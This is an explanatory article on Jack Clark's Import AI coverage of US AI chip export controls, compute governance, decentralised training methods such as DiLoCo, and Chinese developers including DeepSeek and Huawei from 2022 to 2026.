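# Import AI on chip export controls and compute governance, 2022 to 2025

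## Jack Clark, his newsletter and the chip rules of 2022 and 2023

Import AI is a newsletter on artificial intelligence research by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. From 2022 to 2025, Clark followed the American effort to keep advanced AI chips, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, out of China. The United States does this through export controls, rules that require a government licence before anyone may sell or send a listed product abroad. The wider idea behind the effort is compute governance. Computing power, or "compute", comes in physical units that a government can count, so a government that monitors or rations it can influence who builds the most capable systems. Clark covered research that supports this idea and a good deal that weakens it.

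Clark came to the subject from journalism. He writes on the newsletter's page that he was the world's only reporter covering distributed systems, for the technology news site The Register, and then the only one covering neural networks, for Bloomberg. He later became policy director at OpenAI. According to the Sizzltek wiki's *Jack Clark (AI policy expert)*, he left OpenAI in 2020 and later headed policy at Anthropic. An unofficial profile, Prometheus Root's *Jack Clark*, adds that in March 2026 he launched the Anthropic Institute, the company's division for policy and governance research.

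Anthropic sells access to its models, and Chinese developers compete with it. A rule that keeps the best chips out of Chinese data centres therefore helps Clark's employer commercially, whether or not it improves national security.

Most Import AI items open with a headline and a teaser line between ellipses. A few short paragraphs follow, with labels such as "What they did" or "Does it work?", and quote heavily from the paper under discussion. Clark mostly saves his own opinion for a paragraph headed "Why this matters", and the item ends with a link to the source. Each issue ends with a short piece of science fiction. A typical item, in *Import AI 358*, covers an attempt to train large language models on Frontier, a supercomputer at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The labelled paragraphs describe the team's problems with software and communication between chips. Under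 "Why this matters", Clark points out that the largest run used 3,072 of Frontier's 75,264 processors, compares this with Facebook's plan to buy 350,000 Nvidia H100s, and asks how ambitious the government is willing to be.

### Why training takes thousands of linked chips

A model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model's predictions improve. Large models have long been too big for a single chip. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters, which fill 350 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100, the standard data-centre chip from 2020 to 2022, has at most 80 gigabytes of memory. Training needs several times the 350 gigabytes, because the software also stores correction terms for every parameter.

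In issue 299, Clark quoted Nvidia's figure of 24 days on 1,024 A100s to train a model of this size. That is 24,576 chip-days, so a single A100 would need about 67 years, if the model fitted on it at all.

So developers split the work, and the Oak Ridge team combined the three usual methods. Tensor parallelism splits a single large multiplication across chips, which must combine their partial answers before the model's next layer can start. Pipeline parallelism assigns some of the layers to each group of chips, which passes its results to the next group. Data parallelism gives several copies of the model different batches of text, and the copies then pool their corrections. With each method, chips spend part of their time waiting for data from other chips. The wait depends on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours. A regulator who wants to restrict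 large-scale training can therefore target two properties of a chip, its arithmetic speed and its interconnect speed.

### The rule of October 2022

The first restriction came as a surprise at the start of September 2022, when news broke that American officials had ordered Nvidia to stop selling China the A100, its successor the H100, and any chip as good. In *Import AI 301* (2022), Clark called this a significant escalation in a "slow-boiling" process of technological decoupling and identified some "implicit bets" behind it. In his reading, people in the US government were betting that training chips matter too much to sell freely to a rival, and that American chips are meaningfully better than Chinese ones. They might also be betting that AI will yield powerful capabilities, in which case it makes little sense to sell the infrastructure for them to a country with which tension is growing.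 Clark did not say whether he agreed with these bets.

Gregory Allen, who directed AI governance work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, addressed an obvious objection to the September order in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, so shutting it out would send its revenue there to Chinese chip designers, who had lacked the customers to catch up. Allen thought this reasoning was sound as far as it went, but he argued that the order was only part of a policy, and that the rest arrived on 7 October.

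The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* in 2022. The rule set two thresholds for chips and required a licence only for those that met both.

The arithmetic threshold applies to a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, gives the limit as 4,800. Allen's figure of 300 trillion operations per second is the same limit for 16-bit numbers, since 300 × 16 = 4,800. Because of the multiplication, sellers gain nothing by choosing which speed to quote. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and the product is 4,992 either way.

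Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the interconnect limit as a total transfer rate, in both directions, of 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100's rate is exactly 600. Both limits are so close to the A100's specifications that it is hard to believe regulators set them without consulting those figures. Allen explains the interconnect limit as a way to exempt chips that work alone, such as those in game consoles, and restrict those built for large clusters.

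BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", which Allen said made the licence requirement a ban in practice. The requirement applied to every buyer in China, even an American company running a data centre there. In 2015 Washington had imposed a narrower restriction, barring Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies.

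The rest of the rule dealt with the objection about Chinese designers. American firms dominate the software for designing advanced chips, and every advanced chip factory depends on some American equipment. The foreign direct product rule extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology, so BIS could use it to forbid factories anywhere from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers. Allen wrote that the prohibition covered chips of any kind for some 28 Chinese organisations already on a government blacklist.

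China could still try to make the chips at home, but the rule also restricted equipment for producing logic chips at roughly 16 nanometres or below, working-memory chips (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, and storage chips (NAND) of 128 layers or more. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to support such production in China, a serious restriction because these machines need constant attention from the supplier's engineers. China might also build the machines itself, so the rule covered their components too. Berkeley Lab's summary for exporters lists a new control on certain manufacturing equipment and specially designed parts and accessories.

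Allen already saw one weakness in this, because China had expected equipment controls and had been buying far more machinery than its market needed. BIS put parts of the rule into force immediately and the rest within two weeks.

### "Designed to destroy"

Clark covered the controls in one short paragraph of *Import AI 307* (25 October 2022). He recommended Allen's essay as the best single thing to read on them, and said it described overlapping measures "designed to destroy China's burgeoning chip industry". He added that the measures were a huge deal and that the Chinese government would probably respond. The item has no "Why this matters" section, and Clark did not say whether he approved of the controls.

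This summary of Allen is a little too strong. Allen did write of "strangling with an intent to kill", but he was referring to the blacklisted design and supercomputing firms, the chipmaker SMIC's 14-nanometre production line and the memory maker YMTC's most advanced factories. He also wrote that the administration was acting against a limited set of targets. Most Chinese chip production used older technology, which the rule largely left alone, and Allen worried that China might now try to dominate that market.

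The government described its purpose differently. In the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it aimed to keep advanced computing out of China's military modernisation, nuclear weapons development, intelligence collection and surveillance. A year later, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the controls were not meant to hurt China's economic growth and that China would still import "hundreds of billions of dollars of semiconductors" from the United States, according to The Decoder.

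These accounts differ less than they seem to. The 2022 rule also states that China's ability to make advanced chips at home would be contrary to American interests. Preventing that means stopping the firms that are trying to make them, so "destroy" is a fair word in the case of those firms, though not in the case of the Chinese chip industry as a whole.

### The H800, the second rule and the H20

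A chip needed a licence only if it met both the performance threshold and the interconnect threshold. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that a company could "just turn down one lever of a chip" and leave everything else superb. Nvidia did this with the A800 and the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 whose interconnects, Fortune (2023) reported, ran below the limit of 600 gigabytes per second. The H800's interconnect ran at 400 gigabytes per second, but the chip kept the H100's computing speed for AI work, which was more than three times the performance threshold. SemiAnalysis judged the performance of such chips in real AI applications nearly identical to that of the originals, and counted hundreds of thousands shipped to China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained on H800s.

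The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded on 17 October 2023 with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* says BIS acted because the chips still on sale allowed training very close to the cutting edge. The new rule dropped interconnect speed as a test, as The National Law Review noted, so slowing a chip's connections no longer exempted it. Any chip with a "total processing performance", still calculated as speed times bit length, of 4,800 or more now needed a licence.

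That alone would still have let a manufacturer avoid the licence requirement by dividing the H100's power among four smaller chips, each scoring a little under 4,000, and selling them as a set. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the changes as a counter to such workarounds. The rules added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Cutting a chip into quarters leaves its density unchanged, so chips scoring 1,600 or more needed a licence if their density reached 5.92. Export Compliance Daily sets out the figures for a lower tier, which covered data-centre chips scoring from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and those scoring 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2.

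Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 limits. The calculations below use Nvidia's published specifications for the A100 and the H100 family, and figures that circulated in the industry for the H20. Speeds are for 16-bit numbers and exclude the doubling that Nvidia advertises for data with many zeros. The A100 chip measures 826 square millimetres, and the H800 and H20 chips each measure 814.

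| | A100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second | 312 | 989 | 148 |
| Total processing performance (× 16) | 4,992 | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Interconnect, gigabytes per second | 600 | 400 | 900 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Licence for China, 2022 rule | yes | no | no |
| Licence for China, 2023 rule | yes | yes | no |

The H20 falls 32 points below the 2,400 line, and its density of 2.9 keeps it out of the other half of the lower tier. It has only about 15 percent of the H800's raw arithmetic speed. But because BIS had stopped counting the interconnect, Nvidia could restore it to the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second, after weakening it in the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule. A dispute followed in 2025 over whether Nvidia should be free to sell even the H20.

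The second rule also extended the expanded licensing requirements to more countries. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* counts 43, including likely transit points such as Kyrgyzstan, whose chip trade had risen unusually fast. BIS would presume approval for most of these countries, but not if the buyer's ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. In 2022, Allen had warned of a similar risk, that Chinese cloud companies could order more chips than they needed for their data centres abroad and smuggle the surplus home.

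None of the five issues Clark published in the weeks after the second rule, from *Import AI 345* (2023) to issue 349, has an item on it. He did write about other policy matters in those weeks. In *Import AI 346* (2023) he wrote at length about a British government assessment of generative AI and a speech by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and in *Import AI 347* (2023) about academics who wanted governments to monitor large computing clusters. He came closest to discussing the chip rules in *Import AI 348* (2023), in half a sentence about the Chinese startup 01.ai. The company had released Yi-34B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters. Yi-34B scored 76.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 68.9 for Facebook's LLaMA 2. Clark thought 01.ai could become a major player in frontier AI if it managed to keep scaling up "despite the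 tricky domestic compute situation".

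## The argument that compute can be measured and therefore governed

In the next issue, *Import AI 349* (2023), Clark described the idea behind much AI policy that a government can monitor the largest groups of densely networked computers to learn where developers train the largest AI systems, and so control them. He raised it because he had just read Google DeepMind research that weakens it.

Written out in steps, the argument is:

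1. The most capable models need very large amounts of compute.
2. Compute on that scale consists of physical chips, which officials can count and only a few companies can make.
3. A government can therefore find out who is able to train such models.
4. It can therefore set conditions on the use of compute, or refuse to supply it.

Monitoring compute and restricting access to it are separate policies. A government could register every large data centre and still let anyone buy chips. The American export controls do roughly the opposite, denying chips to China while giving Washington little information about what Chinese developers train on the chips they already have.

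### Why compute is easier to control than data or ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest academic statement of the argument. Its 19 authors, several of them at OpenAI, did not all endorse every claim.

The argument starts with how much compute training takes. For notable AI systems, that amount grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. The computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from developers spending more on larger clusters. They kept spending because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls by a steady proportion each time compute grows tenfold. These laws predict particular skills less reliably. In its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI still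 puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at five times a year.

Data and algorithms also go into a model, but anyone can copy them. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA. By contrast, two customers cannot use the same computing power at the same moment, and whoever holds a chip can disconnect it.

Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Microsoft's data centre in Iowa, of the type used to train GPT-4, probably has a capacity above 100 megawatts, and only about 140 sites of that class existed in 2023. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs over 90 percent of data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography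 machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

The cost of compute is also easy to estimate. In *Import AI 367* (2024), Clark used "napkin math" to estimate that a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost $7 million and one of 10²⁶ would cost $70 million.

### Monitoring

A government can know where the chips are without knowing what anyone is doing with them. Most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, and most AI development uses chips rented from cloud companies. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss creating an international registry of AI chips and requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers and report very large training runs. They worry that these reports could leak trade secrets or expose private activity.

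Clark had made his own case for monitoring AI more than a year before the first chip rule. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark asked governments to track AI systematically, as they track inflation or road traffic. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to detect changes. Compute is a small part of the paper. A more typical example is NIST, the US standards institute, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that their accuracy differed between demographic groups.

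Whittlestone and Clark pointed out that the compute used to develop language models is directly related to their potential for benefit and harm. A government that monitors where developers use large amounts of compute may therefore learn early who is likely to build highly capable systems. Their argument for monitoring compute did not extend to withholding it from anyone. They hoped that better information would let governments act earlier and with a lighter touch than regulation.

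One method they suggested was for officials to estimate the compute behind a new result by reading the research paper. This has become less useful because by 2024, as Sastry and colleagues noted, leading developers increasingly kept such figures to themselves. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. Clark remains enthusiastic about measurement in general. In the teaser for an item on tools for measuring AI systems in *Import AI 446* (2026), he promises a "simple policy intervention that works well".

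### Refusal

Export controls are the bluntest way to deny access to compute. Sastry and colleagues also consider chips with physical limits on networking, chips that a regulator could disable remotely, and cloud companies that cut off customers who break safety rules. Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders think superhuman AI would kill everyone, want to go much further. In *Import AI 421* (2025), Clark covered their paper on the technical tools needed to slow or stop AI progress altogether.

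Export controls lose effectiveness over time more than monitoring does. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and chips get cheaper, so a country without the best chips can expect to reach today's level eventually. The compute needed to lead the field keeps rising, so a government that only wants to know who is in front can keep watching a small number of very large sites. Neither policy helps much with specialised systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute.

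Both policies are easiest if large training runs take place in large data centres. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that this might change. Clark had raised the problem about three months earlier, and he returned to it more often than to any other objection.

### DiLoCo

In ordinary data parallelism, the copies of the model exchange corrections for every parameter after each batch of text. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers DeepSeek's V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. One exchange would take about 8 days, and the training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, for a total of about 5,000 years.

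The DeepMind method that Clark described in issue 349 is called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Every cluster of chips starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the data. In the inner loop, each cluster trains its copy alone for up to 500 steps using AdamW, a standard algorithm for updating a model's parameters. The cluster then calculates how much each parameter has changed since the start of the loop and sends only that difference.

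In the outer loop, DiLoCo averages the differences from all the clusters and uses the average to update a shared model. The update uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the earlier updates so that the model does not change abruptly after each exchange. The clusters then receive the updated model and start again.

The clusters exchange data once every 500 steps, so they communicate 500 times less. The DeepMind researchers reported that DiLoCo predicted text better than the ordinary method, although Epoch AI reads the results as a small loss of performance. This reduction in communication is not enough for the biggest models, since dividing 5,000 years by 500 still leaves ten years. Later projects therefore also compress the differences before sending them.

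Clark's big caveat was that DeepMind had trained models of only 60, 150 and 400 million parameters, while commercial models had tens or hundreds of billions. He thought there was reason for scepticism until someone tried the method at scale. He was more certain that the more viable such training becomes, the harder it is to govern AI with "blunt tools targeted at big blobs of compute".

He also listed some open questions, two of which now have at least partial answers. He asked whether the method would work above a billion parameters. In *Import AI 380* (2024), he reported that the University of Cambridge and the startup Flower Labs had trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and he compared the possible result to the file-sharing communities around BitTorrent. He also asked how large the penalty is for adding clusters. According to Epoch AI, going from one cluster to eight reduces performance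 as much as losing a third of the training compute. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 clusters suggests such a run would need six times the compute of a centralised one.

DiLoCo also affects the choice of what to restrict. BIS had dropped interconnect speed from its chip thresholds a month earlier because of the H800, and low-communication training is another reason to doubt that limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relays a warning that restrictions on networking are of "increasingly questionable" use, because large-scale training can now run on about a hundredth of the interconnect bandwidth. The reduction applies to links between clusters, but chips that share a single copy of the model inside a cluster still have to exchange data constantly.

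### INTELLECT-1, INTELLECT-2 and Clark's forecasts

A year after DiLoCo, the startup Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Contributors in several countries trained it on a trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In *Import AI 393* (2024), Clark wrote that it was ten times larger than earlier models trained this way. He also reported how much efficiency was lost by training across long distances, measured in model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's theoretical speed that training uses.

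| Location of the chips | MFU |
|---|---|
| No communication between sites | 43% |
| United States only | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 37.1% |
| Worldwide | 36.2% |

Using machines worldwide therefore reduced useful work by about 16 percent. Epoch AI reports that the contributors' machines computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronising. Those 7 minutes are also about 16 percent of each 45-minute cycle, so synchronising seems to explain nearly the whole loss.

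INTELLECT-1 was not a strong model. It scored 37.5 on MMLU, between Facebook's first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model (35.1) and its successor (45.3), both from 2023. But Clark was interested in how distributed training would affect monitoring. A government can fairly easily find out which cloud customers have 5,000 GPUs. Finding everyone with 100 is far harder, and distributed training could let those people train models too.

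He added that companies short of chips because of export controls could pool what they had. He gave the example of DeepSeek, whose founder complained of the chip embargo in an interview covered in the same issue. This second point is weaker than the first, because pooling lets Chinese companies combine the chips they own but does not bring more chips into the country.

Clark then guessed that the first distributed training run of a 30-billion-parameter model would come by April 2025. That month, in *Import AI 409* (2025), he reported under the heading "Prediction confirmed" that Prime Intellect had begun INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion parameters and 18 contributors across America, Australia and northern Europe.

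This was generous, because the run had only just started and, as Epoch AI explains, Prime Intellect was training an existing model, QwQ-32B, further on reasoning problems rather than building one from scratch. Such work suits scattered computers because most of them only have to write attempted solutions, using a slightly outdated copy of the model, while a smaller group of machines does the training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites benchmark results in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though the reason is unclear.

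Clark made his forecast just after describing two training runs that started from scratch, INTELLECT-1 and a 15-billion-parameter model from Nous Research. If only such runs count, his forecast had not come true by April. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI listed one such run above 30 billion parameters, Nous's 40-billion-parameter Consilience.

In issue 409 he also forecast a run of between 70 and 100 billion parameters by December 2025. The clearest test is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained from scratch over the internet. The run was under way when Epoch AI published its study on 29 December, and Clark covered the finished model in *Import AI 449* in March 2026. His forecast was therefore right if a run counts from its start, which is how he counted INTELLECT-2, and up to about three months too early if the run has to finish. He may have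 been too cautious, because the headline of *Import AI 418* had already mentioned a "100b distributed training run" in mid-2025.

Anyone could also join the training of Covenant-72B without approval, because software on a blockchain scored each participant's contribution and chose which ones to include. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, against 65.7 for Facebook's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. But LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, and Clark called the result "a long way from the frontier". About 20 participants trained the model with 8 chips each, roughly 160 in all, while frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands.

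Clark's forecasts hold up well as forecasts of model size, but size is a poor guide for governing compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² operations and Covenant-72B took nearly 5 × 10²³, an eightfold increase in a little over a year. Frontier runs grow about fivefold a year, from a far higher starting level.

### How much of the argument survives

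Clark discussed this gap in *Import AI 439* (January 2026), reporting on the Epoch AI study. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but the largest were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that if both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that they will meet this decade, mainly because collecting enough chips would be difficult. The largest volunteer computing project so far, folding@home, simulated proteins for medical research. Its peak capacity, sustained for 100 days, would supply about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. A network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's, some $30 billion, could still manage a frontier training run. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and nobody has yet shown that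 training a shared model would pay as well.

Clark accepted that decentralised training would probably never match the frontier. This was a more modest position than his 2023 headline, which described DeepMind as laughing in the face of AI policy. He also saw the growth of decentralised training as a possible benefit as well as a threat to regulation. By his count, only about five companies, all American, could afford to train a competitive model, and pooled compute might let universities, governments and independent groups take part.

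Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of distributed training. In the first, a large company links several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, largely because no single site can get enough electricity. A government can still find those buildings and knows whom to contact. In the second, many owners contribute chips and nobody is in charge. That makes a run harder to detect and could make it impossible to shut down, although no project had yet become fully decentralised when they wrote. Both kinds also make it easier to split a large run among several cloud companies, so that none of them sees a job big enough to report.

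Even so, they expect export controls to stay relevant. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but it does not reduce the number needed, and large companies can adopt any useful technique the volunteers invent. I find no good answer from the sceptics to this argument as it applies to denying developers chips, since a developer who cannot obtain chips has none to distribute.

The sceptics are more convincing about monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, as the strongest critic. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. The paper itself says that frontier training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. Some developers want that to happen. *Decentralised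 AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes a method that divides training into pieces small enough for consumer hardware, and presents it as a direct attack on the compute bottleneck.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that large-scale evasion through distributed training is feasible but costly today, and that chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections could together make such training detectable again.

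A registry tracks chips instead of buildings, so it depends heavily on there being only a few chipmakers. Export controls put that concentration at risk. Sastry and colleagues warned that refusing chips to China strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement, which would be extremely difficult but might succeed over time. The US government could then no longer block access to chips made by that supply chain or count on them being registered.

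## Whether a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back

In an interview that Import AI covered in December 2024 (issue 393), DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng said his company had no plans to raise money: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. The Chinese developers' model designs and training methods were about half as efficient, which doubled the compute they needed. Their models also learned about half as much from the same data, so they had to train on twice as much, which doubled the compute again.

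This fourfold gap would exist even if both sides owned the same number of chips, and the embargo is a further disadvantage. The gap is therefore odd support for Clark's conclusion that compute was the only thing still separating Chinese companies from Western ones. He thought they already had the data, talent, money and intuitions about scaling, and cited Alibaba's Qwen, then the best open-weight model for writing code, and a large Tencent model that broadly beat Facebook's LLaMA 3.1. But Liang was describing a weakness in design, training and the use of data, the skills Clark thought Chinese developers had mastered, and they needed extra compute partly to make up for that weakness.

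### DeepSeek-R1 and distillation

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering and broadly matched OpenAI's o1. In *Import AI 397*, Clark thought most people had missed the most important part of the release.

R1 began as DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model. DeepSeek's researchers first trained V3 on a small set of long worked solutions. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The improved model generated more solutions, and the researchers trained V3 again on these and on examples of more general tasks. Finally, they trained versions of Qwen and Llama, two other companies' models, on about 800,000 of the examples.

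That last step is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The distilled models came close to OpenAI's o1-mini at competitive programming and beat it on a set of mathematics problems. Clark's headline gives the quantity as 800,000 tokens, but it was 800,000 examples, each a whole question with a worked answer. That is still very little data. Even at 10,000 tokens per example, the set would contain 8 billion tokens, while DeepSeek had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion.

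Clark concluded that a government wanting to control AI would have to control compute and electricity, and also stop the written reasoning of strong models from leaking through the websites that offer them. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by hiding o1's reasoning, but Clark thought such controls had become "moot" now that anyone could download R1.

The two issues conflict less than they seem to. In issue 393 Clark discussed who can build a frontier model, and in issue 397 how quickly such a model's abilities spread. He noted that the recipe is easy "if you have a good model to start with", and building one takes compute. DeepSeek had one because it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which the 2022 rule allowed. R1 is therefore poor evidence that chips do not matter. It better supports the view that a lead in chips gives less of an advantage than it used to, since a follower with a decent model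 can copy reasoning skills with little compute once someone releases a strong reasoner.

### What DeepSeek's $5.576 million leaves out

V3 became famous for its low cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates that cost by multiplying the chip-hours used for the final version by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
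| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change one part of a design to see what difference it makes. The figure also leaves out wages and the reinforcement learning that produced R1. The rent is hypothetical too, because DeepSeek used its own cluster. For a company under export controls, the hard part is getting 2,048 good chips at all, which an hourly price does not reflect.

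Trial runs quickly add up to a lot of chip time. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an American open model, describes a search for the best learning rate, the setting that determines how far each update moves the parameters. The developers tried four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That is about 37,000 chip-hours for one stage of post-training, seven times what DeepSeek lists for all of V3's post-training.

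The number is believable for what it covers. The general formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, close to the reported 2.8 million. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many small networks, only a few of which process each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, at six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek saved compute through good design, and the usual relationship between compute and model size still held.

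### Huawei's models and machines

Chinese developers can also use the Ascend AI chips that Huawei designs. In spring 2025 Huawei published three papers on what these chips could do, and Clark covered all three.

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a language model with 135 billion parameters that Huawei trained on 8,192 Ascend chips. Clark saw this as an important sign that developers could train large systems on a Chinese-designed chip. He mistakenly gave the training data as 12.3 trillion tokens. The three phases he lists, of 12, 0.8 and 0.4 trillion, add up to 13.2 trillion, the figure in Huawei's paper.

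Huawei reported a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of over 50 percent, partly due to better pipeline parallelism. It gave each group of chips several small pieces of the model and balanced the work among them, which cut the chips' idle time from about 30 percent to 7 percent.

Unlike V3, which is a mixture of experts, Pangu Ultra uses all its parameters on every token. By the same rule of thumb, its training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3's. Clark judged the model good but not world-leading. It beat V3's base version on some tests of code and mathematics, and tied or lost on others, including MMLU. Huawei had enough chips for a run of this size, but its design was much less efficient than DeepSeek's.

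Huawei's next model, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), was a mixture of experts with 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active at a time. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 chips. In *Import AI 412*, Clark rated its performance as roughly on a par with R1's.

Mixture-of-experts models put more load on the connections between chips, because each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts. This suits Huawei's Ascend chips poorly, since they move data slowly relative to how fast they do arithmetic. Huawei simulated about 10,000 model designs to find one that suited the hardware. It also moved much of the traffic from the slow links between machines to the fast links inside them, and scheduled the rest to run during computation.

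Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) rose from 18.9 percent on a cluster of 4,000 chips to 30 percent on one of 6,000. Each chip processed about 240 tokens per second, up from about 150, so the larger cluster does not explain the gain. Clark took this as a sign that Chinese chips were maturing, chiefly through better software.

The third paper, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), is about running models. It describes a machine that fills 16 racks and connects 384 Ascend chips so closely that they can work almost as a single computer. When the machine ran R1, each chip produced 1,943 tokens of output per second. DeepSeek's H800s averaged 1,850, though that was in daily service and Huawei's figure comes from a test. Huawei also claimed to beat published results for the H100 and H800, but only after dividing output by each chip's theoretical speed,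 which helps a slower chip.

Clark, in *Import AI 417*, called this "a fully decoupled stack", with a Chinese model, Chinese software and mostly Chinese-designed chips, though he added that the chips were "most likely fabricated abroad – for now". He had made the same reservation about Pangu Ultra, mentioning rumours that TSMC had manufactured the Ascend series. Epoch AI cites a teardown that confirmed this, finding processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in the Ascend 910C, the chip used in CloudMatrix. In 2025, then, Huawei had shown that it could design a substitute for Nvidia's chips and write software for it, but it was still unclear whether China could manufacture one in quantity.

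### A 4-bit number format

Developers can also cope with scarce chips by using shorter numbers, which let each chip do more arithmetic. In *Import AI 454* (2026), Clark covered Huawei's tests of HiFloat4, a format with only 4 bits per number. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so 4-bit formats like this one store numbers in blocks that share a scaling factor. HiFloat4 uses blocks of 64 numbers with three levels of scaling. In Huawei's tests, it increased a model's prediction error by about 1 percent over ordinary 16-bit training, compared with 1.5 percent for MXFP4, an industry standard.

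Clark suggested that export controls were "perhaps" pushing Chinese companies towards this kind of efficiency, because China was being "starved of frontier compute". His caution was sensible, since Nvidia has its own 4-bit format even though it faces no embargo.

A later version of *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes Nvidia's format, which comes within 0.14 percentage points of HiFloat4 but needs an extra scaling step for training to work. Taghian, Peng and colleagues explain that no Ascend chip could yet run HiFloat4 directly, so they simulated it with 16-bit arithmetic and measured no gain in speed or energy use.

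### How many chips Huawei can make

The best evidence on quantity is a 2026 study by Epoch AI, which estimates the chip output of Huawei and Nvidia. It converts different chips into H100 equivalents using their total processing performance.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100 equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |

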